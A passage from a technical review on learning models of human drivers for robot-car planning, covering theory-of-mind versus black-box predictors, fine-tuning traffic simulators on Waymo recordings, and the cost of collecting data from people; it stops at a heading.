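Swamy and colleagues simulated the driver as well as the cars, because comparing methods on real roads would have required expensive trials in which robots fail around people. The simulation also let them know the driver's goals exactly. They published the study as a conference paper in March 2019 and as a revision in May 2020. The two versions use different driving tasks, and the merging task is from the revision. They also reach different conclusions about whether black-box models ultimately perform best.

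### The simulated driver

Trucks block the robot car's lane, and a driver is approaching in the next one. The robot car earns the most reward by pulling in ahead of her, but a planner can find this plan only if its model predicts that she will slow down.

The driver chooses her actions by maximising a reward of her own. In the 2019 version, this reward gives points for forward progress and takes them away for getting close to the other car or the lane markings, for leaving the road, and for accelerating or turning too sharply. Swamy and colleagues tuned the weights until her driving looked natural. She plans five steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again. If $u_R$ is the robot car's plan, and $x_R$ and $x_H$ are the states of the two cars, her plan is

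$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_R,x_H,u_R,u_H).$$

The formula gives the simulated driver access to the robot car's plan. This avoids an endless regress in which each side plans around the other's predictions, but no real driver has this information.

### Five learners

The researchers compared five ways of learning to drive around her:

| Learner | What it fits | Its data |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | The weights in the driver's reward | Drives in which the robot car keeps a constant speed near the driver |
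| Black-box, off-policy | A neural network that predicts the driver's actions | The same drives |
| Black-box, on-policy | The same network, refitted repeatedly | Drives in which the robot car follows plans made with its current model |
| Black-box, idealised exploration | The same network | Drives under the policy that is optimal against the true simulated driver |
| Model-free | The robot car's own policy | The car's own attempts |

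To make the case as favourable as possible for a theory of mind, the experiment gives the theory-of-mind learner the right features and the right account of how the driver plans. The learner finds the weights on those features by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that best explains the recorded actions. It then solves the driver's planning problem with those weights to predict her response to a candidate plan.

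Both kinds of model started from recordings of the driver alone on the road. The researchers trained each model five times for each amount of data and scored it on a harder subset of the starting positions used in training.

The model-free learner was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that earned more reward. Across four training runs, it needed several orders of magnitude more data than the other learners and still earned less reward. The others had the equations of motion for both cars and could plan with them while driving. PPO had to learn everything by trial and error, and it explores by adding random noise to its controls, which rarely produces a manoeuvre as precise as a merge. In the 2019 version, PPO first practised alone on the road, but this did not help much, and once the driver was added the policy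 performed as badly as it had at the start.

### Why recordings and refitting both failed

After the initial training, the theory-of-mind and black-box models made very similar predictions but led to different plans. With the theory-of-mind model, the car could merge ahead of the driver before it had any data on how she reacts to another car, while with the black-box model it let her pass.

The difference comes from how the planner improves a plan. It calculates how the car's total reward $R_R$ changes when the plan changes, given the predicted response $\hat u_H$:

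$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \hat u_H}\,\frac{\partial \hat u_H}{\partial u_R}.$$

The last term is what the car can gain by changing the driver's behaviour. The network was trained only on data of her driving alone, so its prediction hardly depended on the car's plan and this term was close to zero. The planner therefore treated her as an obstacle on a fixed course. In the theory-of-mind model, the driver is penalised for being close to another car, which keeps this term away from zero.

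A simplified example shows what each model can learn from mild interactions. Let $c$ measure how far the car cuts into a driver's path, from 0 to 1, and let $b$ be how hard she brakes. Suppose she maximises $wcb-\tfrac12 b^2$, where the first term is the benefit of gaining distance and the second is a penalty for braking. She then brakes by $b=wc$. If the recordings contain values of $c$ up to 0.1, and she brakes by up to 0.05, fitting a theory-of-mind model gives $w=0.5$, which correctly predicts braking of 0.5 when $c=1$. A black-box model that always predicts no braking is off by at most 0.05 on these recordings, but by 0.5 in a full merge. Even a network that fits the mild reactions perfectly may predict almost anything at $c=1$.

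The off-policy data in the experiment were of this mild kind, because a car that drives past at constant speed has little effect on the driver. Merging requires a much larger effect on her. The theory-of-mind learner improved with these data, but the black-box learner did not.

Refitting the black-box model on live data, the usual remedy for covariate shift, also failed, which surprised the researchers more. The model was self-confirming because the car never tried the merge, so the new data never contradicted the model. The results were similar when the researchers removed the limits on how hard the cars could accelerate and turn.

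A theory-of-mind model can get stuck in the same way. If the simplified driver's recordings all have $c=0$, she never brakes, whatever $w$ is, so the data cannot determine $w$ and the model leaves it at its starting value. In the experiment, training on the driver alone happened to leave a nonzero weight on avoiding the other car. The researchers acknowledge that with a different starting point and no interaction in the recordings, their theory-of-mind learner would have performed like the failed black-box learners, and that on-policy data might not have rescued it.

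### Data from the best policy

The idealised learner's data came from the policy that is optimal against the true driver, so they included the missing examples of her reacting as a car pulled in ahead. This time the black-box model improved, although it needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind learner.

It is less clear how well the black-box model learned to merge, because the researchers describe the result in two ways. In the main text, they write that it reached the theory-of-mind learner's performance. In the caption of the reward graph, they write that it waited on average for the driver to pass before merging, while the theory-of-mind learner merged ahead most quickly and earned the highest reward. Both descriptions could be true if some of the five trained models merged ahead and others waited, or if waiting lowered the reward only slightly from some starting positions.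 The experiment therefore supports the claim that examples of strong reactions help a black-box model, but it is weaker evidence that they are enough for the model to merge ahead reliably.

This learner could also exist only in a simulation, because the researchers had to know the driver's true reward to compute the optimal policy, and the learner was meant to remove the need for that knowledge. They suggest two substitutes that they did not test: recordings of people interacting with one another, and ordinary exploration, which would take more data and include more bad drives.

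### Drivers who break the assumptions

No real driver matches a theory of mind exactly, so the researchers also changed the simulated driver without telling the theory-of-mind learner:

| Driver | What changed |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | She cannot see cars in her blind spots |
| Lane prediction | She leaves a lane as soon as the robot car angles towards it |
| Myopic | She plans only one step ahead |
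| Uneven distance | She keeps more distance lengthways than sideways |
| Bounded controls | She can accelerate and turn only half as sharply |
| Blind-spot protective | She dislikes having a car in her blind spot |
| Panicking | She has bounded controls and stops if a car is less than two car lengths behind |
| Aggressive | She tries to stay in front of the robot car |

The theory-of-mind learner initially did better than the black-box learner with every driver. With more data, the black-box learner caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the researchers gave the black-box learner data from the idealised policy wherever they could. One would expect the black-box model to do better eventually because it is more flexible, and wrong assumptions limit how well a model can fit.

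The theory-of-mind model's predictions were wrong, but they sometimes led to better plans. The planner looks only a short way ahead and searches for improvements close to its current plan. Suppose that pulling in ahead of the aggressive driver actually scores 2 points less than waiting over the five steps the planner considers, because the cars get close, but then gains 1 point per step for another fifteen. Merging ahead then scores 13 points more than waiting over the whole drive, but a planner with an accurate model waits because it considers only the first five steps. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver will back off, merging looks better within those five steps, so the car merges. In the experiment, the theory-of-mind model overestimated how much the aggressive driver would slow down, and the car forced its way in and collected a higher total reward.

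This is a poor reason to use wrong models, because the error happened to compensate for a shortsighted planner and could make the planner's weakness worse in another task. A longer planning horizon is a better remedy. The result also counts as good only under the reward function, which the researchers wrote to make the car hurry, and the car cut off a driver who was trying to stay ahead.

The researchers also tested models trained on the original driver with the changed drivers, without retraining. The myopic, bounded and panicking drivers go more slowly, so the merge chosen using the theory-of-mind model worked even better than before. The black-box model predicted badly on these unfamiliar inputs and earned less reward. The theory-of-mind model also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with an obstructed view. Both models performed as well as before with the lane-predicting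 and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behave much like the original.

### The earlier task and the opposite conclusion

In the 2019 version, the robot car starts behind the driver in the same lane, and its reward gives forward progress ten times as much weight as her reward does. The car does best by pushing forward so that she moves aside, while leaving the middle of the lane as little as possible. Swamy and colleagues trained the theory-of-mind and black-box models 30 times for each amount of data and tested each on 25 starting positions. They did not include an idealised learner.

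| | 2019 version | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Get past a driver ahead in the same lane | Merge ahead of a driver in the next lane |
| Off-policy black-box model | Fails to learn to pass | Fails to learn to merge ahead |
| On-policy black-box model | Nearly matches theory of mind with about 100 times the data | Does not improve |
| Changed drivers with whom black-box overtakes theory of mind | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |

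On-policy data probably worked in the earlier task because the initial errors were optimistic. With no data, the car drove forward and crashed into the myopic driver. Such attempts provide data on how the driver reacts to a car close behind, so refitting corrects the model. In the merging task, the initial error was pessimistic, so the car never made the attempt that would have exposed it. The initial training may have contributed, since a network trained on recordings of a driver alone learns that she ignores other cars. The researchers note in the revision that when a robot starts behind a person and accelerates to move them out of the way, random predictions can be as useful as accurate ones.

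The abstract of the conference paper states that black-box approaches "eventually dominate" when enough interaction data is available, but the results in that version are narrower. With the original driver, the theory-of-mind learner continued to perform better. The black-box learner began to outperform it after about 900 samples with the driver who keeps uneven distances, and after about 500 with the myopic driver. The black-box learner also did far better with the panicking driver, whom it passed at full speed in another lane while the theory-of-mind car barely squeezed past. Swamy and colleagues therefore had evidence that black-box models do better when the theory of mind is wrong enough, but the later task showed that this also depends on the planner and the data. In the revision, they still expect black-box models to do better on average with enough of the right data.

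In both versions, off-policy recordings were sufficient for the theory-of-mind learner but not for the black-box one. This is the most important finding for the cost of data, because it suggests that assumptions about people can replace some live interaction. But the evidence comes from one simulated driver with a few variations, one theory of mind and two short driving tasks. In the main comparison, the theory of mind was a copy of the program that generated the data. The researchers call their results a few data points about hypothetical human behaviour and do not claim to have settled which model to use.

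### Accurate predictions and useful ones

Later studies of self-driving software confirm that a better predictor need not produce better driving. Developers usually score a predictor by its average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compares this score with how well a simulated car drives when a planner uses the predictor. The two differed substantially with both planners tested, and in one case larger errors correlated with better driving. Scoring only the best of several predictions for each situation reflected driving performance better, but a large gap remained.

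One reason is that many errors do not affect the robot's decision. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) used regret to find the interactions in which a wrong prediction made the robot perform worse. Retraining the predictor on only those interactions, 23% of the deployment data, was competitive with retraining on all of it. The robot still had to go through all the interactions to find them, so the method reduces the data needed for retraining but not the amount of live interaction. Searching past interactions also cannot provide data on a merge that the robot never attempted.

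Another reason is that a planner may need to consider several things a driver could do, while an average error rewards one good guess. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) scores predictors on diversity as well as accuracy. In its simulations, based on recorded traffic, the combined score reflected driving performance better than the traditional error did. Diverse predictions would help with the merging car only if they included yielding and the model linked yielding to the car's own plan.

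### Hybrid models

The researchers who ran the merging experiment hoped for models that rely on assumptions about people when data are scarce and become more flexible as data accumulate. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) built such a model for *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. They first trained a neural network to play well with a copy of itself on many kitchen layouts, which requires no human data. They then used its weights as the starting point for a model of a human player. This builds in the assumption that people try to do the task well, so human data are needed only to train the model on how they fall short.

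The "human" was again a program, though its creators had fitted some versions of it to real players. It played one game on each of 40 layouts, and half of these games served as training data. On five new layouts, an ordinary network trained on this data never delivered a soup when paired with itself, whereas the hybrid's score was much closer to the simulated human's. Their prediction losses were almost identical, so predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Human players wait in about 55% of time steps because the game runs fast, so the ordinary network could achieve a low loss by giving too much probability to waiting.

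Yang and colleagues also trained robot partners against these models. Partners trained with the hybrid did best on almost every layout, although sometimes by a small margin. Those trained with the ordinary network did worse than partners that assumed optimal play. As in the merging task, a poor data-driven model can be less useful than a crude assumption. The starting assumption still has to suit the people, and optimal play may suit a panicking driver much less than a cook who differs from an optimal player mainly in being slow.

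MIRROR, a method by Chen, Fong and Soh (2022), further restricts what human data can change. A robot first learns a model of the world and a policy for the task itself. To model a person, it keeps this policy and inserts small adjustable parts called implants. One implant might hide objects beyond a certain distance, for a driver in fog, and another might shift the actions the policy chooses. Human data changes only the implants. In three simulated domains, this took less data and gave more accurate models than training a network to copy people's actions. In a study with 21 people in a driving simulator, warnings planned with such a model led to fewer collisions in poor visibility. An implant for blind spots would probably fit Swamy and colleagues' driver with an obstructed view, but engineers have to think of the right kind of implant first.

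A network can also learn a theory of mind from data without having one built in. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviews experiments in which networks trained on many artificial agents learned to infer goals and, to some extent, false beliefs. The review concludes that some built-in structure about rational action is probably still necessary, because standard networks had trouble separating what is true from what appears to be true. Large language models are another source of knowledge about people, since they have learned from a great deal of text about them. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) proposes using these models to predict people without any data from the task.

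Recent driving planners account for the car's effect on other drivers. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a planner in which the car and the surrounding drivers repeatedly respond to each other's predicted plans, and reports clearly better results in interactive traffic than existing methods. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) also probes how cooperative nearby drivers are. In a simulated merge, it found a gap while four comparison planners stayed cautious or failed to find one. Probing provides the evidence that the on-policy learner never collected, although the drivers here were again simulated and a formula set their cooperativeness. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), still lists as future work a way to test whether such models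 behave realistically in situations unlike their training data.

### When the theory of mind meets recorded drivers

The main comparison by Swamy and colleagues assumed an accurate theory of mind, in a version that follows earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt a driver model from that earlier work and fitted it to 5,581 lane changes on German motorways. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them. The researchers then tested each of the other 3,279 fitted models in the scene it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where the other cars would go. Only 40.2% changed lanes as the person had, while 26.7% collided and 15.0% left the road. The model planned just a fifth of a second ahead, about six metres at motorway speed, so these failures don't rule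 out every reward-based model. But they show that the advantage that a theory of mind had in Swamy and colleagues' simulation could disappear if engineers choose the wrong features or planning horizon.

Learning more of the structure from data can help. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) treats a tight cut-in as a game between two imperfectly rational drivers and learns what they value from recordings. The best of its learned models was right in 51.0% of its cut-in predictions, compared with 4.4% for an older, similar game model whose values came from physical formulas. The older model was designed for lane changes in general, which partly explains the gap. The comparison does not include a black-box network.

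General-purpose language models don't need fitting, but their assumptions are harder to inspect. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, control pairs of cars in a simple merging task that people had also done. With both models, as with people, the car with the larger projected lead tended to go first, but neither model responded to differences in speed as people do. In merges without a collision, Gemini left an average gap of 3.84 metres, compared with 3.85 for people, but it collided in 25.45% of its trials, compared with 2.83% for people. The o3 model never collided but left gaps of more than nine metres. A robot car that practised with o3 would meet drivers more careful than real ones, and it could learn to rely on more room than people give.

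## Models fitted to recordings of people

Recording drivers is much cheaper than experimenting on them, so researchers have far more recordings than experimental data. The self-driving company Waymo publishes a large collection of recorded traffic. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) trains on about 487,000 of its scenes, each 9.1 seconds long. A model fitted to such scenes can simulate road users who react to a car under test, whereas replayed drivers follow their recorded paths even if the test car is in the way.

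Errors still compound in the rollouts of fitted models, and correcting them with DAgger would require an expert to label every state the model reaches.

### Why people cannot relabel the simulated states

Each Waymo scene provides one second of history and leaves eight seconds to simulate. If a model makes two decisions per second for each of ten road users, one pass through the training scenes produces about 78 million states to label. Coarser feedback is also slow. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary study in which ranking a traffic simulation could take a person more than 40 seconds. At 40 seconds each, one judgement per scene would take about 5,400 hours. After the next update the model visits different states, so people would have to repeat the work.

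The labels would also be of doubtful value, because somebody looking at a diagram of a simulated junction can only guess what a driver would do. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action, but a model of people has to be trained on the actions people would take, including when they brake late or misjudge a gap.

Engineers also cannot recreate the simulated states and watch what happens. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues point out that a predicted state may be dangerous to reach, like an upside-down helicopter, or impossible, like a pendulum off the circle it swings along. Similarly, a traffic model may predict that two cars overlap.

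### Corrections from the recording

*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced Data as Demonstrator, a method that gets corrections without an expert or new data. A recording shows where the system was at every moment, so the method uses it in place of the expert.

Engineers first fit an ordinary one-step model to pairs of consecutive recorded states, $(x_t, x_{t+1})$. They then start the model at the beginning of each recording and roll it out. At time $t$ the model has reached a predicted state $\hat x_t$, which differs somewhat from $x_t$. The method pairs this predicted state with the next recorded one and adds

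$$(\hat x_t,\; x_{t+1})$$

to the training data. Engineers refit the model on all the pairs, roll it out again and repeat, then keep the model with the lowest error on separate validation recordings.

Suppose a driver is following another car and the recorded gap shrinks from 10.0 to 9.8 metres in one step. At the start of that step, the model's rollout has drifted to a gap of 10.5 metres. The new training pair teaches the model to go from 10.5 to 9.8. This correction stops the error from growing, but it is not a true observation of the dynamics, because a real driver at 10.5 metres would probably close the gap more slowly.

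DAgger's guarantee for no-regret learners also applies here, where $\epsilon_N$ is now the error of the single model that best fits the pairs from all $N$ rounds. For linear models with a regularised squared loss, about $T$ rounds are enough for at least one model to have a total error over $T$ steps in proportion to $T\epsilon_N$. The proof assumes fresh recordings in every round, but in practice every round reuses the same ones.

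In his thesis, Venkatraman (2017) reports that with a smooth regression model, the method reduced the multi-step error by 45% for a simulated pendulum, 57% for a pole on a cart and 43% for a helicopter. With random forests, which average many decision trees, the helicopter's error fell by only 0.3%.

In a test on a real slot car, Data as Demonstrator made an unstable linear model stable. The ordinary model's largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, so an error in the corresponding direction would grow about 38-fold in 300 steps. With the correction, the eigenvalue was 0.9986, and the error would shrink by a third over the same number of steps. The two models were almost equally accurate at 50 steps, but at 300 steps the error was 0.54 for the ordinary model and 0.03 for the corrected one, on a track whose positions run from 0 to 1.

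### When the recorded target is wrong

A driver at a junction may have several correct continuations from the same state, unlike a pendulum, which has only one. Suppose a recorded driver turns left at 10 metres per second, while the model's driver goes straight on at the same speed. After 1.5 seconds, the recorded car is 15 metres down the left-hand road and the simulated car is 15 metres past the junction. Half a second later, the recorded car is 20 metres down its road. Data as Demonstrator trains the model to move the simulated car to that point in the same half second. The car would have to cover 25 metres at 180 kilometres per hour, cutting across the corner regardless of any obstacles.

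The simulated driver had done nothing wrong, since many real drivers go straight. If 60% of drivers go straight and 40% turn left, a model that reproduces these shares perfectly will still choose differently from the recorded driver in 48% of its rollouts, and each of those rollouts would produce a false correction.

Venkatraman recommends leaving out points where the rollout has drifted far from the recording. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) say in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* that this wastes most of the rollouts for traffic. Leaving them out also requires a distance limit that suits both a motorway and a car park. A three-metre deviation may be trivial at high speed but put a parked car in the wrong bay.

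### Staying close to the recorded choice

Zhang and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, proposed CAT-K ("closest among top-K"). Their model, SMART, chooses each road user's next half-second of movement from a list of 2,048 short movements, much as a language model chooses the next word. It gives every movement a probability, so it can represent a driver who may turn or go straight.

The model first learns by behaviour cloning, until its likely movements include the ones people make. Fine-tuning then starts from the beginning of a recorded scene. At each step and for each road user, the procedure takes the $K$ movements that the model considers most likely. It carries out whichever of them ends nearest to the recorded next position. If $m(s_t,c)$ is the position that movement $c$ leads to from the simulated state $s_t$, and $s^{\text{rec}}_{t+1}$ is the recorded next position, the movement carried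 out is

$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K} d\big(m(s_t,c),\,s^{\text{rec}}_{t+1}\big),$$

where $d$ measures distance. The training target comes from the same formula, except that the search covers all 2,048 movements. The model learns to give this target a higher probability. The next step then starts from the position the simulated car has reached, which may be slightly off the recorded path.

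At the junction, the three most likely movements might be going straight, braking and a gentle left turn, while the recorded driver turned sharply left. With $K=3$, the simulated car takes the gentle turn and ends up half a metre outside the recorded path. The target at the next step is a movement that brings it back half a metre, which a driver could do. The rollout includes the model's inaccuracy but keeps the recorded driver's decision to turn left.

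$K$ sets how far the training data are on-policy. With $K=1$ the rollout always follows the model's first choice. With $K=2{,}048$ it follows the recording as closely as the list of movements allows, which amounts to ordinary cloning. Zhang and colleagues compared several settings on 880 validation scenes, using the realism score of Waymo's challenge, where higher is better:

| Rollouts used for fine-tuning | Realism score |
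|---|---|
| None (cloning only) | 0.7581 |
| Most likely movement every time ($K=1$) | 0.6361 |
| Random choice among the five most likely | 0.6478 |
| The same, without rollouts far from the recording | 0.6860 |
| CAT-K, $K=5$ | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K, $K=16$ | 0.7604 |
| CAT-K, $K=32$ | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K, $K=64$ | 0.7602 |

The states in the second row all come from the model's own behaviour, but fine-tuning on them did far more harm than good. On-policy states help only if they come with usable labels, and a recording provides usable labels only near its own path. Even $K=5$ was too small, presumably because often none of the five candidates out of 2,048 was close to the recorded movement.

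### Waymo's challenge and the results

Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge asks a model to continue a scene for eight seconds, in 32 versions, with up to 128 road users. The score measures how probable the recorded future is under the simulated ones. For each road user, the scoring program sorts features such as speed into 20 bins and finds the share of simulated values in each bin. It then looks up the share for the bin that contains the recorded value. If $\hat P_{d,a}(k)$ is the share for feature $d$ and road user $a$ in bin $k$, the score for a scene is

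$$\sum_d w_d\Big[\prod_{(a,t)}\hat P_{d,a}\big(k^{\text{rec}}_{d,a,t}\big)\Big]^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs of road user and time step, and the weights $w_d$ add up to 1. In the 2025 rules, collisions and leaving the road have a weight of 0.25 each, and eight other features share the rest.

Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because people's speeds vary, so the correct distribution spreads over several bins. Pei and colleagues' model scores 0.97 on collisions, which rarely happen in the recordings, but only 0.39 on speed. The differences between good models' scores are therefore small.

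In the 2024 challenge, a version of SMART with 7 million parameters, fine-tuned with CAT-K, scored 0.7702. It beat a cloned SMART with 102 million parameters, which scored 0.7614. The earlier cloned model with 7 million parameters had scored 0.7591, but only part of the 0.0111 improvement comes from CAT-K. Zhang and colleagues also searched for better training settings, which raised the score from cloning alone to 0.7671. Fine-tuning with CAT-K added the remaining 0.0031, which is more than the 0.0023 that SMART had gained from fourteen times as many parameters.

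They also fine-tuned a different kind of model to drive a single car. In this planning task, CAT-K reduced the collision rate by 25.7% compared with cloning, from 5.68% to 4.22%, and the off-road rate by 33.9%, from 0.53% to 0.35%. If these rates are percentages of the 880 scenes, the number of scenes with a collision fell from about 50 to 37, and the number with off-road driving from about five to three. The collision result is more convincing than the off-road result.

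In the planning task, always following the most likely movement, which had ruined the traffic model, reduced collisions almost as much, to 4.33%. It also brought the car closest to the recorded path on average, but it raised off-road driving to 1.38%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since training pulls every option towards the recorded one. A path halfway between two sensible choices can have a low average error and still lead off the road.

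### Rewards and matched distributions

Newer methods train the model on rollouts of its own actions and score each rollout as a whole. They don't need a correct next movement at every step, but they do need a reward. Distance from the recorded path is a poor reward because, as Ahmadi and colleagues argue, a simulated driver who gets into a dangerous situation should deal with it, and abruptly returning to the recorded path may be the least realistic thing to do.

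Both Ahmadi and colleagues and Pei and colleagues therefore use Waymo's realism score itself as the reward. The difficulty is that the score describes a set of 32 rollouts, while training needs to know which of them were good. Ahmadi and colleagues compute the score again with each rollout left out. If $S_{-i}$ is the score without rollout $i$, that rollout's reward is

$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{-j}-S_{-i}.$$

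For example, leaving out each of four rollouts in turn might give scores of 0.780, 0.776, 0.778 and 0.778, which average 0.778. Leaving out the first rollout improves the score, so its reward is −0.002. The second rollout's reward is +0.002 because leaving it out lowers the score.

Pei and colleagues instead compare the score with a fixed threshold of 0.77, about the level the model had already reached, and reinforce rollouts that exceed it. They place this stage between two rounds of CAT-K because training on the reward alone made the model forget some of what it had learned from the recordings. On a small validation set, the score was 0.7734 after one round of CAT-K, 0.7740 after the reward stage, and 0.7746 after the second round. These gains are so small that the result on the full test set is better evidence. Replacing their algorithm with any of three standard reinforcement learning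 algorithms made the model worse than CAT-K alone.

Engineers can also choose a reward by hand. In *RIFT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model learns from recordings to propose realistic paths, then is trained in a physics simulator to rank them by a user-defined reward. *RIFT* simulated the candidate paths without letting the surrounding vehicles react after the first step. A follow-up, *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), updates the predictions for those vehicles at every step so that they can react, but a prediction model determines how they respond.

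In *Flow-ERD*, Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) try to match the distribution of the model's rollouts to that of recorded behaviour. They minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over the model's rollouts, where $q$ is the probability of a rollout under the model and $p$ is its probability in the data. This divergence is high when the model produces behaviour that people never show, but it can be low even when the model omits some of what people do. For example, if 90% of drivers go straight and 10% turn, a model in which everybody goes straight has a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards variety.

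They report the following results under the 2025 rules. The diversity figure measures how far apart a model's rollouts of the same scene are. It comes from a validation set.

| Method | Realism, test set | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, cloned | 0.7814 | 0.166 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.149 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.7857 | 0.151 |
| Pei and colleagues | 0.7858 | not given |
| Hwang and colleagues, before fine-tuning | 0.7845 | 0.186 |
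| Hwang and colleagues, fine-tuned | 0.7878 | 0.168 |

The last row gives the highest score among the published methods compared. CAT-K's score of 0.7846 is not comparable with its 2024 score of 0.7702, because Waymo changed the rules and added a measure of red-light running. The best method scores 0.0064 higher than plain cloning.

Fine-tuning made the simulated traffic more realistic by this measure but less varied. CAT-K was about a tenth less diverse than SMART. The last row shows training without the extra term for variety. When that term was added with a small weight, diversity recovered to 0.183, while realism on the validation set fell only from 0.7876 to 0.7869. Rare manoeuvres such as U-turns also reappeared. For testing a self-driving car, this variety may matter more than a slightly higher realism score, because the driver who causes trouble is often an unusual one.

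### What recordings cannot show

All these methods reduce compounding error by keeping a model's rollouts close to recorded traffic for longer, but none of them adds a new observation of a person. The corrections in Data as Demonstrator and CAT-K come from the recorded path, and the realism score compares rollouts with the recorded future. For example, if no recorded car pulled in eight metres ahead of a driver, fine-tuning on those recordings cannot show how the driver would react.

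Two models could be identical except in close merges, where the driver always brakes in one model and never brakes in the other. A planner would merge ahead with the first model and wait with the second. If the recorded scenes contain no close merges and neither model produces any when continuing them, both models get the same realism score. Even if close merges occurred in 0.1% of the scenes, a model that got all of them wrong would lose at most 0.001, because each scene's score lies between 0 and 1. This loss is less than a third of the gap between CAT-K and the best method.

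More varied rollouts don't solve the problem either. The variety in the recordings comes from what different people did in the situations they met, but a new policy for the robot car creates different situations. The model may produce a wide range of reactions to a close merge, but if the recordings contain no merges like it, all of those reactions are extrapolated.

A realism score measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Before engineers rely on a planner, they also need to know whether people respond to its actions as the model predicts. To test this, they have to fix the new policy, write down the model's predictions, run the policy among people and compare the results with the predictions. They can do part of this test with recordings by removing all the closest merges from the training data, fitting the model to the rest and checking its predictions on the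 merges they removed. A model that fails this check is unlikely to extrapolate well to even closer merges. Even if the model passes, it has been tested only on merges that human drivers chose to make, often because the other driver had already left room.

### Two tests with real people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used live partners to test a model fitted to recordings. They recorded pairs of people playing five kitchen layouts from the cooking game *Overcooked* and fitted a model of a human player by behaviour cloning. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial partner to play alongside this model. For comparison, they trained other partners without human data, by letting them play with copies of themselves or with a population of artificial players.

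The partners trained without human data did very well with each other, but they had learned to rely on a teammate who played as they did. When paired with a separate human model, fitted to held-out recordings, they did much worse than the partner trained on human data. The gap was smaller when the partners played with real people. Testing with a second model from the same set of recordings therefore overstated the benefit of training on human data, perhaps because the two human models shared errors that real players did not.

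The researchers repeated the comparison with a planning algorithm in place of reinforcement learning. Knowing about people helped the planner only if it had the exact model of the human it was playing with. A slightly wrong model left it open to model exploitation. The partner trained by reinforcement learning had practised with a model whose actions varied, and the researchers found that its advantage came from adapting to the other player's actions.

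This is good evidence that recordings of people working with each other can prepare a system to work with people, even though nobody in the recordings had played with that system. But the game suited the method. Players choose among a few actions in a small kitchen, so recordings of ordinary play include many of the situations that a new partner creates. They would also show players blocking each other's way and resolving it. The merging car's recordings, by contrast, may contain no examples of the reaction it needs.

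Developers of conversational assistants often have a language model play the user, so that they can evaluate an assistant without recruiting people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with real ones on 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on mathematics problems or on writing a document. They checked whether the simulated users wrote messages similar to those of real users, and whether the resulting ratings of the assistants agreed with people's own.

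The best simulators received a profile of the person they were imitating, including background and writing style. These simulators' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks, where 1 would mean the same order. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the simulator puts two cases in the same order as people about three times out of four. That is useful for discarding a clearly bad assistant, but less useful for choosing between two good ones.

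The researchers then used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants. An assistant that asks more questions than its predecessors, or refuses more often, is a new policy, just as a car that merges more closely is. A simulator's agreement with the recorded conversations cannot show whether real users would answer the new assistant's questions patiently or give up.

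## What it costs to collect data from people while a system runs

Engineers can only test whether people respond to a new policy as the model predicts by running that policy among people. This places demands on two groups. Label-givers steer the system or tell it what it should have done. Modelled people are those whose behaviour the model has to predict, such as a driver a robot car merges in front of. Label-givers usually know they are helping to train a system, while modelled people may not.

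| What a round uses up | Label-givers | Modelled people |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Watching, correcting and labelling | The encounter itself and any delay the system causes |
| Resets and equipment | Putting objects back, running a test vehicle | Returning to the start, if they are taking part in an experiment |
| Mistakes by the system | More corrections | Waiting, hard braking or injury |
| Goodwill | Fatigue, and worse labels as a result | Avoiding the system or refusing to use it |

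Mistakes and lost goodwill are worst in the early rounds, when the model is still poor. Swamy and colleagues warn that bad early performance can harm adoption as well as safety, although they did not measure this. Lost goodwill would also distort the data. If a delivery robot blocks a hospital corridor in its first week, the staff who mind most may take another route, and later recordings would then mainly show staff who mind less.

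The measurements below concern people who provide labels. They come from studies that train policies, mostly for robots that handle objects or steer around obstacles, so they are only indirect evidence about models of people.

### Asking for fewer labels

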